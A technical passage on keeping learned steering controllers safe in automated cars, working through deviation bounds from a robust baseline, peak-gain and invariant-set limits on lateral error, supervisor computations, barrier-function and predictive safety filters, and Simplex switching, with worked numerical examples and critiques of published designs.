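to have no positive eigenvalue. A solver looks for the P whose ellipsoid extends least in the direction of the lateral error, repeats this for a range of values of α and keeps the best result. The test resembles the one for the energy gain, but the term αP is new. It makes the effect of old deviations fade, and without it a deviation that never ended could go on adding to V indefinitely.

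### A worked example on a straight road

The numbers that follow are a calculation made for illustration and do not describe any published design. A car with a wheelbase L of 2.5 metres follows a straight road at speed v. Its lateral error is e, its heading error h and its executed steering angle δ. If the angles are small and the tyres don't slip,

ė = v·h

ḣ = (v/L)·δ

δ = −k₁·e − k₂·h + Δ

The two terms with k₁ and k₂ are the baseline's command. Let k₁ be 0.1 radians per metre and Δ_max 0.03 radians, and let the car start on the path, pointing along it. Together the equations give

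ë + (v·k₂/L)·ė + (v²·k₁/L)·e = (v²/L)·Δ

which has the same form as the equation for Lelkó and Németh's indoor car. How the loop reacts depends on its damping ratio, ζ = k₂/(2√(k₁·L)). With these values the square root is 0.5, so ζ simply equals k₂.

With k₂ = 1, the car moves to a new position without overshooting, so the learned controller pushes the car farthest from the path by holding the deviation at its limit. The car then settles Δ_max/k₁ = 0.30 metres from the path.

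With k₂ = 0.5, the car overshoots. A constant deviation takes it out to 0.35 metres from the path before it settles at 0.30. The car goes farther if the deviation flips from one limit to the other each time the car reaches its greatest distance from the path, which happens every 18 metres, or every 1.8 seconds at 10 metres per second. The successive peaks, on alternating sides, are then 0.349, 0.406 and 0.415 metres, and they approach 0.417. No deviation within the bound takes the car farther than that.

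The peak gain gives this limit directly. If g(t) is the lateral error after a very short, sharp kick of the steering (the impulse response), the peak gain is the integral of |g(t)| over all time. The worst deviation is the one whose sign always matches that of g, so that every past kick pushes the car the same way at the final moment. For this loop with ζ below 1 the integral is

(1/k₁)·(1 + M)/(1 − M), with M = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

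M is the fraction by which the car overshoots after a sudden constant deviation. At ζ = 0.5, M is 0.163 and the peak gain is 1.39 times its value at ζ = 1, which is 1/k₁.

| | k₂ = 1 | k₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled error under a constant deviation | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Error suggested by the energy gain | 0.30 m | 0.35 m |
| Worst error (from the peak gain) | 0.30 m | 0.42 m |
| Limit proved by the best ellipsoid | 0.33 m | 0.47 m |
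| Largest total steering angle | 0.068 rad | 0.081 rad |

The ellipsoid gives a looser limit than the peak gain, but it covers other starting points. For k₂ = 0.5, it extends to 0.47 metres in lateral error and 0.088 radians in heading error. A car that starts 0.4 metres to one side, parallel to the road, is inside the ellipsoid, so its lateral error will never exceed 0.47 metres.

The worst error is proportional to Δ_max, so a designer can also calculate the largest Δ_max allowed by the room in the lane. If the lane leaves 0.85 metres on each side, the loop with k₂ = 0.5 tolerates a deviation of 0.85 × 0.1/1.39, or 0.061 radians.

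Late corrections alone could make a learned controller steer from side to side every 18 metres. In simulation, Lelkó and Németh saw large, rapid steering oscillations from networks trained with a heavy penalty on lateral error. Slow weaving is the problem in this loop, since rapid oscillations do little damage when the car's position can't follow them.

### Why an energy gain below 1 does not cap the error

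For the loop with k₂ = 0.5 in the table, the energy gain gives an estimated error of 0.35 metres, but the actual error can be about seven centimetres larger. The 0.35 metres is how far the car swings when the deviation is a sine wave with a peak of 0.03 radians and the most harmful wavelength, here about 44 metres of road. The learned controller's deviation need not be a sine wave, and one that jumps between its limits has the same peak but more energy.

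Suppose the designer sets the largest acceptable lateral error, e_max, to 0.35 metres, uses constant weights and considers only how the deviation affects the lateral error. The weighted energy gain γ is then 0.99, the same value that Lelkó and Németh accepted for their baseline. The design passes the test γ < 1, but the car can still end up 0.42 metres from the path.

A deviation that stays at its limit forever has infinite energy, so the inequality that defines γ gives no bound on the lateral error. Over a drive of finite length, the inequality bounds only the mean square of the error, which in the example is at most 0.12 square metres. In a one-minute drive, that bound alone would allow an error of two metres for 1.8 seconds if the car followed the path perfectly for the rest of the minute. The loop in the example can't do this, but showing that requires the peak gain or an invariant set.

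For a linear loop with one input and one output, the peak gain is at least as large as the energy gain. In the two-state example, it exceeds the energy gain by at most 27 percent, however poor the damping. A standard result limits the peak gain of a loop with n states to 2n + 1 times the energy gain, which is a factor of 21 for ten states. H-infinity baselines add their own internal states to those of the car, so the 27 percent limit can't be relied on in a real design. A lateral-error weight that discounts brief errors, like the one with the time constant T_e, makes γ even less informative about a short excursion.

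An H-infinity design does prove something about permanent deviations, though. Its matrix inequality is strict, which leaves a little room for a fading term, so the same function V also satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −α·V + γ·|w|²

for some small positive α. If the disturbances w never exceed a fixed size, V can't grow beyond γ·|w|²_max/α, and the state stays inside an ellipsoid. The errors are therefore bounded for as long as the linear model holds. But γ doesn't tell the designer how large that ellipsoid is, and it may be much wider than the lane.

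### Computing a limit on the peak for a real design

For a baseline designed at one fixed speed, the peak gain is an integral of one simulated response. Abdelraouf and colleagues point out that this integral generally has no closed form and that a simulation has to stop at some point, leaving a remainder. They integrate up to a chosen time and bound the remainder with an inescapable ellipsoid. On a lightly damped test system with a peak gain of 4.307, the ellipsoid alone gave an upper bound of 4.63. Integrating the first 20 seconds and using the ellipsoid only for the remainder lowered the bound to 4.310.

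Ellipsoids can also give bounds that are far too cautious. For a system in which one part reacts a hundred times faster than the other, the ellipsoid bounded the gain at 10.46, more than three times the true value of 2.88, which comes from integrating the response. (The paper prints 3.04 as the exact value, but the response is the difference of two decaying exponentials with separate gains of 1 and 2, so the total can't exceed 3.) A more flexible shape, defined by a fourth-degree function of the state instead of a quadratic one, reduced the bound to 5.77. Cars with slow steering corrections and fast tyre dynamics are somewhat similar, so a loose ellipsoidal bound doesn't necessarily mean the baseline is bad.

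Simulation errs in the other direction, by underestimating the worst case. Abdelraouf and colleagues also tried to construct the worst input by choosing, at each moment, the one that pushed V up fastest. On a well-damped two-state system with a peak gain of 0.318, this input reached only 0.310, about 2.5 percent short. Simulated drives with a well-trained network could fall short by much more, because the network's outputs aren't chosen to produce the worst case.

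The steering effort needs a slightly different test, because the deviation affects the steering directly as well as through the car's motion. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) gives a test for outputs of the form z = C·x + D·Δ. One matrix inequality limits V as before, and another limits |z|² by a combination of V and Δ². Any μ for which both inequalities have a solution is an upper limit on the peak gain.

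All of this assumes the designer knows the car's coefficients. If tyre slip halves the car's response to steering in the example, the damping ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.35 and the worst error rises from 0.42 to 0.56 metres, although the settled error stays at 0.30. Checking a few values like this isn't enough if the response can also change during the drive. For that case, Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints*, split the loop into a known linear part and an unknown part. They describe the unknown part only by inequalities that its inputs and outputs must satisfy, with recent moments weighted more heavily than old ones. Two matrix inequalities then limit the peak gain for every unknown part that fits this description. Related methods for computing reachable states had mostly assumed disturbances of finite energy,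 which rules out a deviation that never ends.

Their method can also take into account that an uncertain coefficient is constant, which makes the limit less cautious. This distinction is useful for a car because its mass is uncertain but hardly changes during a drive, while the grip of the road may change within a few metres.

A designer can also target the peak gain from the start. In *A simplified LMI approach to ℓ1 Controller Design*, Oberoi and Cockburn instead minimise an upper bound on the peak gain, which a solver can do reliably and which can be combined with other design goals. A steering baseline designed this way would have a peak requirement on lateral error, because the lane edge is a hard limit, and an energy requirement on quantities such as comfort.

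### Where the example stops describing a car

The equation for the lateral error does not contain speed when it is written in terms of distance travelled instead of time. The model therefore predicts the same worst-case error, 0.42 metres, at walking pace and at 200 kilometres per hour, which is implausible.

The model leaves out the force the tyres must supply. A steering angle δ makes the car accelerate sideways at v²·δ/L. A deviation of 0.03 radians alone produces 1.2 m/s² at 10 m/s and would require 10.8 m/s² at 30 m/s, which is more than ordinary road tyres can deliver even on dry asphalt. Once the tyres reach their limit, extra steering no longer makes the car turn more, so the baseline's corrections stop working as the proof assumes.

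In the loop with k₂ = 0.5, the baseline's correction can add to a badly timed deviation, producing a total steering angle of up to 0.081 radians. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the car reaches their limit at that angle at about 16 metres per second (56 kilometres per hour), or at 40 kilometres per hour if a wet road halves the grip. Both speeds are lower in a bend.

Slip also changes the car's response well before the limit. For Nezami and colleagues' 2,500-kilogram car, at a steering angle of 0.03 radians and a speed of 30 metres per second, the linear tyre model gives a steady sideways acceleration of 5.9 m/s², while the formula without slip gives 9.0 m/s².

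One remedy is to make Δ_max inversely proportional to the square of the speed. To keep the deviation's share of the lateral acceleration at 1.2 m/s², the bound in the example would have to be 0.0033 radians at 30 m/s. The learned controller could then move the car by only a few centimetres, which may be enough on a motorway.

The 0.42 metres depends on other conditions besides grip. The table shows the effect in the example, with k₂ = 0.5, when one condition fails and the others hold.

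| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The car responds to steering as modelled | Half the response raises the worst error to 0.56 m |
| The tyres have enough grip | The result no longer applies above about 56 km/h on a dry road, 40 km/h on a wet one |
| The car starts on the path and parallel to it | An initial heading error of 0.1 rad takes it 0.27 m off with no deviation at all |
| The baseline measures the lateral error exactly | A 10 cm measurement error acts like 0.01 rad of extra deviation and raises the worst error to 0.56 m |
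| The steering reacts without delay | The loop becomes unstable at a delay of 0.36 s at 10 m/s, or 0.12 s at 30 m/s |
| The road is straight | A bend of 50 m radius acts like 0.05 rad of extra deviation unless the baseline steers for it in advance |

Several of these can fail together, and their effects don't simply add. For instance, a delay reduces the damping, which makes the loop more sensitive to everything else. The supervisor can't compensate for these failures by enforcing Δ_max more strictly, because the deviation bound already holds in every row.

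### What the published vehicle designs prove

For the LPV baseline, Németh proves stability and an energy gain below γ, but does not bound the peak. In the related design where the network supplies the reference signal, he chooses the weight on the tracking error to set the steady-state error, which corresponds to the 0.30 metres in the example, not the 0.42. Extending the proof to the peak looks feasible because the LPV design already uses a single matrix for all grid points. If one matrix P also passes the ellipsoid test at every grid point, and the grid is fine enough, the car can't leave the ellipsoid even while its speed and the multiplier change.

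Nezami and colleagues lack proofs for their predictive controller under disturbances, but this gap does not affect their invariant set. The set is defined for a simpler control law, which steers in proportion to the state with gains that depend on speed. By definition, this law keeps the modelled car inside the set. It could therefore serve as a baseline, but only for the very small deviations that their disturbance limits allow.

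The paper uses the simple Euler rule to turn the continuous equations into steps of 0.1 seconds, so a set that is invariant for its discrete model need not be invariant for the car those equations describe. At 15 metres per second, the lowest speed permitted, the paper's coefficients damp the yaw-rate error at a rate of 20.6 per second. In the continuous equations, that damping alone would shrink the error to about an eighth of its size within one step. The Euler rule instead multiplies the error by 1 − 2.06, so it changes sign and grows slightly. Shorter steps or an exact conversion would fix this, but the set would have to be recomputed.

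Predictive control usually relies on a terminal set, a safe region in which every plan must end. Lelkó and Németh leave this set out of their supervisor and argue that the baseline replaces it, because the states that the baseline can control determine the safe set. This is reasonable, but they do not compute those states. Their proof covers only stability and the energy gain, so the true worst lateral error could exceed the simulated 0.92 metres, even in the same simulator.

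At a fixed speed their baseline loop is linear, so the missing number is easy to calculate. Integrating the absolute impulse response from the deviation to the lateral error, and multiplying by 0.164 radians, would give the largest error that the deviation alone can cause in the model. If the result were below 0.92 metres, a proof would partly support the simulated figure, but the effects of road curvature, measurement noise and changes of speed would still have to be added. If it were above, the deviation bound alone would not keep the car within the limit even in the linear model, and staying within it would depend on the supervisor's other safeguard, which checks the predicted lateral error at every step.

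## How the supervisor computes each command

At every control step, the supervisor enforces the deviation bound with a subtraction and two comparisons. Most of the computing time and difficulty come from enforcing another condition, which limits where the car will be a moment later.

### One control step

The procedure below follows Lelkó and Németh, except that their practical version makes the prediction in step 3 with a different command.

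1. Read u_L, u_R and the measured state of the car.
2. Clip the difference between the two commands to the deviation bound: Δ = min(max(u_L − u_R, −Δ_max), Δ_max).
3. Predict the lateral error that the car would reach with u = u_R + Δ.
4. If the predicted error is within the limit e_max, execute u.
5. If not, search for the command closest to u_L that respects both the deviation bound and the error limit, and execute that.
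6. If no such command exists, set Δ to zero and brake as hard as possible.

Step 5 is a constrained least-squares problem:

minimise (u_R + Δ − u_L)² subject to |Δ| ≤ Δ_max and |e_pred| ≤ e_max

where e_pred is the predicted lateral error, which depends on Δ.

Suppose the bound is 0.15 radians, the baseline commands 0.05 and the learned controller proposes 0.25. Clipping reduces the difference from 0.20 to 0.15, and the car steers at 0.20 radians if the prediction is acceptable. If the learned controller had proposed 0.12, the difference would have been 0.07, so clipping would have left the proposal unchanged.

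The supervisor clips the speed command in the same way, using a separate bound. Lelkó, Németh and Gáspár (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Vehicle Control for Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Tracking*, allow a deviation of 0.15 in steering and 0.1 in speed (presumably radians and metres per second), predict two steps ahead and set e_max to 0.4 metres. They simulated a one-tenth-scale car on a scaled-down section of the Bahrain Formula 1 circuit. The car strayed almost 0.8 metres from the centreline under the learned controller alone, but stayed within 0.4 metres with the supervisor.

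### When the predicted error changes the command

Németh and colleagues use a very simple prediction. With heading ψ, position X and Y, speed v, wheelbase L and preview time T, the car's next heading and position are

ψ⁺ = ψ + (v·T/L)·tan u

X⁺ = X + v·T·cos ψ⁺

Y⁺ = Y + v·T·sin ψ⁺

The predicted lateral error is the distance from the new position to the nearest waypoint on the path.

A car with a wheelbase of 0.3 metres is driving at 2 metres per second through a left-hand bend with a radius of 3 metres. It is already 0.30 metres inside the centreline and points 0.10 radians further inwards than the path. The preview time is 0.2 seconds, e_max is 0.40 metres, and the two commands are again 0.05 and 0.25 radians. All these values are illustrative. At the clipped angle of 0.20 radians, the predicted error is 0.418 metres, which exceeds e_max. The acceptable angle closest to the learned controller's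 0.25 radians is 0.167 radians, where the predicted error is exactly 0.40 metres. The deviation is then 0.117 radians, which is within its bound, so the lateral limit determines the command.

Measuring the distance to waypoints instead of to the line between them can trigger needless interventions. If the waypoints are half a metre apart, a car exactly on the path can appear to be 25 centimetres off it.

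When the search covers both steering and speed, Lelkó and Németh's objective adds the squared change in steering, in radians, to the squared change in speed, in metres per second. A steering change of 0.1 radians therefore counts as much as a speed change of 0.1 metres per second, although it affects the path far more. A designer who would rather slow the vehicle than reduce its steering should give the steering term more weight.

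Because of the sines and the waypoint search, this is not a standard quadratic program (a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which solvers handle quickly and reliably). Németh gets one by using a linear model for the prediction and replacing unknown disturbances by their worst values. In his cruise-control version, the command is a driving or braking force F, and the gap to the vehicle ahead must satisfy

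d + (v_ahead − v)·T + (a_min − F/m)·T²/2 ≥ d_safe

where d is the present gap, m the car's mass, and a_min combines the hardest braking expected of the vehicle ahead with the worst road disturbance. If the gap is 20 metres and closing at 3 metres per second, a_min is −6 m/s², T is one second and d_safe is 15 metres, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. Németh adds a mirror-image condition for a vehicle behind. If both vehicles are close enough, no force satisfies both conditions.

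The supervisor chooses both the multiplier ρ and the deviation Δ in u = ρ·u_R + Δ, which creates a small numerical problem because different pairs can produce the same command. With u_R at 0.10 radians, ρ = 2 and Δ = 0.064 produce the same command as ρ = 1.5 and Δ = 0.114. The objective has the same value for both pairs, so the solver needs an extra preference, such as a small penalty on Δ, to choose between them.

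### Which command to check

To save time, Lelkó and Németh's supervisor first predicts the lateral error with u_L. If the error is within the limit, the supervisor clips the deviation and the car executes the resulting command. Otherwise, the supervisor runs the optimisation. This is not always equivalent to solving the full problem, although Lelkó and Németh describe it that way, because the car may execute a clipped command whose lateral error was not predicted.

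Suppose the car from the example has run wide in the same bend. It is 0.38 metres outside the centreline and points 0.30 radians outwards. The baseline still commands 0.05 radians and the learned controller 0.25, though a sharper baseline would steer more here. The predicted error with the learned command u_L is 0.387 metres, so the check passes. But the car executes the clipped command of 0.20 radians, which removes part of a necessary correction and raises the predicted error to 0.415 metres, over the limit.

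Lelkó and Németh remark that clipping does not necessarily break the lateral limit and that a tight bound can help keep the vehicle within it. That holds when the learned controller cuts the corner, but not when it steers back towards the path.

Checking the clipped command avoids this problem and takes no longer. Clipping gives the command closest to u_L within the deviation bound. If that command also passes the prediction check, no other permitted command can be closer to u_L, so it solves the full optimisation problem exactly and the optimiser doesn't need to run. Checking the clipped command also avoids an unnecessary optimiser run when u_L would break the limit but the clipped command wouldn't.

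In the run-wide example, the corrected procedure finds no solution because the bound allows at most 0.20 radians of steering. The emergency rule then sets Δ to zero, which removes 0.15 radians of useful steering and leaves only the baseline's 0.05 radians. Without the effect of braking, the predicted error rises to 0.49 metres.

Setting Δ to zero makes sense if someone has shown that the baseline can recover from the states in which the rule applies. Lelkó and Németh don't have that result, so a better emergency rule would probably be to brake while executing the permitted command with the smallest predicted error. This wouldn't weaken the baseline's proof, which already covers every deviation up to Δ_max.

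Maximum braking has a drawback too, because tyres share their grip between braking and cornering. A tyre that uses 80 percent of its grip to brake has 60 percent left for cornering, and one that uses all of it has none. The baseline's steering proof assumes the tyres have grip left for cornering, so it doesn't cover an emergency stop in a bend.

### Why a short prediction can run out of solutions

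A command that passes the check now may lead to a state from which no command passes. At top speed, the small car needs almost 80 centimetres to slow down for a tight bend, but a prediction of two 50-millisecond steps covers only 35 centimetres. Every check therefore passes until the car is within 35 centimetres of the bend, when it is too late to slow down enough.

The supervisor lacks recursive feasibility, the property that an acceptable command exists at every future step. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) identifies its absence as the most consequential weakness of existing filters that look only one step ahead. Because steering and brakes have limits, a car can enter a state that is still safe but makes a later violation unavoidable.

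A robust invariant set for deviations up to Δ_max would close this gap if it lies entirely within the lateral limit. From any state inside the set, every clipped command passes the check, and the optimiser never has to run as long as the vehicle behaves as modelled.

It is easier to find a set that the car cannot leave under the baseline steering alone. The supervisor should then require the next state to lie in this set. Setting Δ to zero always satisfies that requirement, so the search cannot fail. Limiting only the lateral error is too crude because it leaves out heading and speed. A car 0.30 metres off the path and pointing at the wall may be unable to avoid hitting it, while a car 0.39 metres off and parallel to the path may be in no danger.

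*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) uses a similar filter without such a set. The filter simulates several candidate steering rates over a short horizon and applies the admissible one closest to the learned controller's proposal. In 30 ordinary test runs, the root-mean-square lateral error was almost the same with the filter (0.386 metres) as without it (0.387 metres). When the car started up to 4.2 metres from the path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. The paper therefore presents it as a practical aid, not a safety certificate.

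### Computation time

Lelkó and Németh timed their controllers on a desktop computer in two sets of simulations. They compared the supervised controller with learning model predictive control, which improves its plan from lap to lap, and with model predictive contouring control, which optimises progress along the track using a nonlinear vehicle model. The table gives the shortest and longest step times in milliseconds.

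| | Python, learning predictive control | Matlab, contouring control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0.89–2.27 | 0.96–2.47 |
| Learned controller with baseline and supervisor | 4.7–29.0 | 4.2–25.9 |
| Predictive controller | 19.7–24.4 | 57.5–171 |

The supervised controller was faster on average than learning predictive control, but its slowest step took longer (29.0 milliseconds versus 24.4). The slowest step matters more than the average because a control loop has to finish every step on time. The supervised controller was clearly faster than contouring control on both measures.

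The supervised controller's slowest step took about six times as long as its fastest, probably because most steps end after clipping and one prediction, while a few need the full optimisation. Those few occur when the car is about to break the lateral limit, so a computer sized for the average step would finish those steps late, when the supervisor is needed. The measured maximum isn't a guaranteed upper bound, since another track or state could require a longer search.

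If the supervisor has only one steering angle to choose, it can test a fixed number of angles between u_R − Δ_max and u_R + Δ_max instead of running the open-ended search. If Δ_max is 0.15 radians, 31 evenly spaced angles would be 0.01 radians apart, and the computing time would hardly vary. The supervisor also needs a default command ready in case it runs out of time.

Checking whether to switch controllers takes much less time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst for the decision part of a Simplex design on a mobile robot. The hardware and task differ from Lelkó and Németh's, so the timings are only roughly comparable. The slowest decision still took almost 150 times as long as the average one.

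### Limiting a reference instead of a command

The learned component can also work one level higher and supply a reference, such as a path or a speed, which a robust controller then follows. Németh gives this version a second, simpler source of references. It produces a reference r_0 that meets the safety requirements but ignores comfort and economy. The learned component proposes r_L, and the supervisor passes on

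r = r_0 + Δ, with Δ = min(max(r_L − r_0, Δ_min), Δ_max)

Németh's thesis gives the two limits in the wrong order in this formula and in the one for the multiplier ρ. The printed version always returns the lower limit, whatever the learned component outputs. The order is correct in the thesis's formula for the deviation of a steering command.

This version is convenient for paths because the deviation bound is in metres, like the safety requirement. If the supervisor keeps the reference within 0.3 metres of a safe path, and the controller keeps the car within 0.2 metres of the reference, the car stays within 0.5 metres of the safe path. This still requires a proof that the peak tracking error is at most 0.2 metres for every reference the supervisor may pass on. Németh also points out that an engineer who can't change the existing controller can instead look for the widest range of references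 that it handles safely.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to drifting, where a car corners with its rear tyres at the limit of their grip. A learned planner proposes the curvature that the car should follow, a filter corrects it, and a predictive controller computes the steering and drive force. In simulation, the filter reduced the trained planner's mean lateral deviation by 26 percent. But the predictive controller took 48 milliseconds on average in a loop that runs every 50 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for the filter or for slower steps.

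### Barrier functions and predictive safety filters

Two other families of filters also pick the command closest to u_L that satisfies a safety condition, but neither requires that command to be near a baseline command.

| | Condition on the command | Needed at design time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation bound with error check | Close to u_R, and predicted lateral error within e_max | A baseline proved for every deviation up to Δ_max | No command meets both conditions |
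| Barrier-function filter | The safety margin may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it | A margin function for which a permitted command always exists | The condition requires more steering or braking than the car has |
| Predictive safety filter | A complete planned manoeuvre stays safe | A vehicle model and a safe end state, or a proven fallback | The end state is missing, the model is wrong or the solver is late |

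A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −c·h

with a positive constant c. With c at 2 per second, a car half a metre from the limit may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a car 10 centimetres away at up to 0.2. If the car obeys this rule at every moment, h never becomes negative. For a model in which the command enters linearly, the rule is linear in the command and the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program.

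The difficulty is that a steering angle doesn't change the lateral error directly. It changes the heading, which then changes the error. The rule therefore has to be applied twice, once to the remaining distance s = e_max − e and once to the resulting margin c·s − v·θ, where θ is the angle at which the car points towards the limit. For small angles on a straight road, this gives

u ≤ (L/v²)·(c²·s − 2·c·v·θ)

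When the small car is travelling at 2 metres per second, 10 centimetres from the limit and heading 0.10 radians towards it, a c of 5 allows at most 0.0375 radians of steering towards the limit. At 20 centimetres and a heading of 0.5 radians, both margins are still non-negative, but the formula requires at least 0.375 radians of steering away from the limit. A car whose steering stops at 0.35 radians can't turn that sharply, so the quadratic program has no solution. With c at 3, the filter would have intervened earlier and kept the car out of that state. The main design task is therefore to find an h and a c for which the car always has enough steering, and Xu and colleagues note that no general method exists for this.

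*Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) corrects a learned steering command using a barrier function based on the smallest distance measured by a laser scanner. The optimisation is very quick because it chooses only the steering angle. The paper describes the guarantee as local and instantaneous, so it doesn't extend to the next bend.

Barrier filters can also make a car drive badly even when the safety condition holds. Jäger and colleagues warn that near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off and make the commands chatter. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding a filter to a stable controller can cause endless oscillations, unwanted resting points and unbounded trajectories, among other effects. A deviation-bound supervisor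 can also leave a car weaving, though a stable linear baseline rules out unbounded trajectories in the model.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter with foresight on a full-size drive-by-wire car. A trained neural network estimates, for each state, how much safety margin the best possible driving would preserve over the next few seconds. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per step. When a human driver tried to race around an oval, the filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians and slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second as it entered the bends. The car stayed on the track.

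A correction of 0.6 radians, in a car whose steering range is 0.71, overrides most of the driver's command. A bound on deviation from the driver's command would not permit that correction, but a bound on deviation from a baseline would, if the baseline's command were the safe one. The weak point of Dallas and colleagues' filter is the learned margin. Even their better-trained networks failed about 8 percent of the time, and those with less training failed 30 percent of the time or more. The filter solves its quadratic program correctly in both cases, so these failures come from relying on a network's estimate of which states are safe.

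A predictive safety filter plans a sequence of commands that stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. The car executes only the first command, then the filter plans again. If it finds nothing better, it can use the rest of the old plan. This fallback provides recursive feasibility, but only if each plan ends in a safe state. Zhou and colleagues' drifting filter plans ten steps ahead and limits the lateral error to 1.5 metres, but places no condition on the plan's final state. It also assumes that speed, yaw rate and sideways slip stay constant over those ten steps. Early in training, the car still accumulated errors large enough to reach the 5-metre threshold for ending the run.

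Xu and colleagues use standstill as the safe end state. Before accepting a command, their filter simulates every vehicle braking to a stop along its route and finds the smallest clearance on the way. This clearance serves as h in the barrier condition. After an accepted command, each vehicle can still make the stop the filter checked, so a permitted command always exists. The proof applies to a simple vehicle model without tyre slip and requires all vehicles to cooperate and exchange data without delay. In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the filter prevented every collision, while the existing filters they compared it with either allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or braked fully far more often.

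*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a filter that relies on a fallback manoeuvre can be too cautious. It checks whether the fallback would still work after a command, not whether the learned controller would drive on safely. For example, if the fallback is to brake, and braking mid-bend would make the car run wide, the filter prevents the car from taking the bend at that speed, even if the learned controller could do so safely.

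The baseline already on a supervised vehicle is a good candidate for the fallback. The supervisor could simulate one step of the clipped command, then the baseline steering while the car brakes to a stop, and accept the command only if the car stays within the lateral limit throughout. If the next proposal fails this test, the car carries out the stop that passed one step earlier. The supervisor would then have already checked setting Δ to zero and braking from almost the same state, instead of treating it as a last resort. For the small car at 3.5 metres per second, stopping at 4 m/s² takes 0.875 seconds, so the supervisor would have to simulate about 18 steps of 50 milliseconds instead of two. The simulation would also need to include tyre slip and the grip lost to braking, since the car may have to stop in a bend.

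## Switching to the baseline instead of limiting the deviation

If the supervisor has already checked that the baseline could still keep the car safe after the next command, that command does not need to resemble the baseline's. The Simplex architecture therefore executes either the learned command u_L unaltered or the baseline command u_R. The deviation is either zero or the full difference u_L − u_R, with no limit Δ_max.

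A supervisor that always picked the baseline would be safe but useless. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) therefore aim for the supervisor to never let the system enter an unsafe state and, within that limit, to let the unverified controller drive as much as possible. How much it can drive depends largely on how much of the recoverable set the designers find, because the supervisor has to treat any uncertified state as unrecoverable.

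### The switching rule

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines a recoverable set S of safe states. A car that starts in S and drives on the baseline alone never leaves S. The definition doesn't account for deviation from the baseline, because there is none after the baseline takes over. S can therefore be larger than the robust invariant set that a deviation-bounded design needs.

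At the start of each control period, the supervisor predicts where the car would go if it held u_L for the whole period. It executes u_L only if

- the car passes through no unsafe state during the period, and
- the car is in S at the end of the period.

Otherwise, the supervisor executes u_R. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) states the rule in this form. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes it as checking what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on.

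The proof is a short induction. Suppose the car is in S at the start of some period. If u_L passes both tests, the car stays safe during the period and ends it in S. If u_L fails either test, the baseline drives and keeps the car safe and inside S. Either way, the car starts the next period in S, so the same argument applies. A car that starts in S therefore always stays safe, whatever the learned controller proposes.

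Checking the intermediate states is necessary because a fast car could clip a wall and be back on the track when the period ends. Maderbacher and colleagues need to check only the end state because their model includes a marker that stays set once the car has broken a rule.

The example of a small car shows how much difference the proposed command makes. The car travels at 2 metres per second, has a wheelbase of 0.3 metres and steers by at most 0.35 radians. It is heading towards the edge of the track at an angle of 0.30 radians, and the baseline rescues it by steering away at full lock until it is parallel to the edge. If the tyres don't slip, the turning radius r is 0.82 metres, and the rescue needs r·(1 − cos 0.30), or 3.7 centimetres, of sideways room. The car moves 10 centimetres in one 50-millisecond period. These illustrative figures give the following takeover points.

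| Learned command for the next period | Distance from the edge at which the baseline must take over |
|---|---|
| Full lock away from the edge | 3.7 cm |
| Straight ahead | 6.6 cm |
| Full lock towards the edge | 10.7 cm |

A supervisor that checks only the current state must assume the worst command, so it always takes over at 10.7 centimetres. One that also checks the actual command can let a well-behaved controller drive much closer.

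In Damare and colleagues' tests, the neural controller's commands arrived one period late. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because the supervisor checks whatever command arrives against the current state. A delay between the supervisor and the wheels is more serious, and the supervisor must then start its prediction from where the car will be when the command takes effect. The proof for the baseline must also cover commands that stay constant for a whole period, as they do on a computer, rather than assuming the baseline reacts continuously.

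### Handing control back

After a takeover, the baseline steers the car back into S, but the learned controller may immediately propose the same bad command. With 50-millisecond periods, control could switch up to 20 times a second. Designers therefore make the baseline drive for a minimum time, called the dwell time, before control can return to the learned controller.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) sets the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest time the baseline needed to return to the path in simulation. At the baseline's top speed of half a metre per second, the robot covers about six metres in that time. The dwell time is meant to prevent instability, since switching between two controllers can destabilise a system even if each is stable on its own.

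Others hand control back when the situation has improved instead of after a fixed time. Damare and colleagues use a barrier function h and return control when

h ≥ m·η·|dh/dt|

where η is the control period and m a number of periods. At its present rate of change, h would then take at least m periods to reach zero. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, wait until the learned controller's proposals have been safe for 25 periods, or 1.25 seconds.

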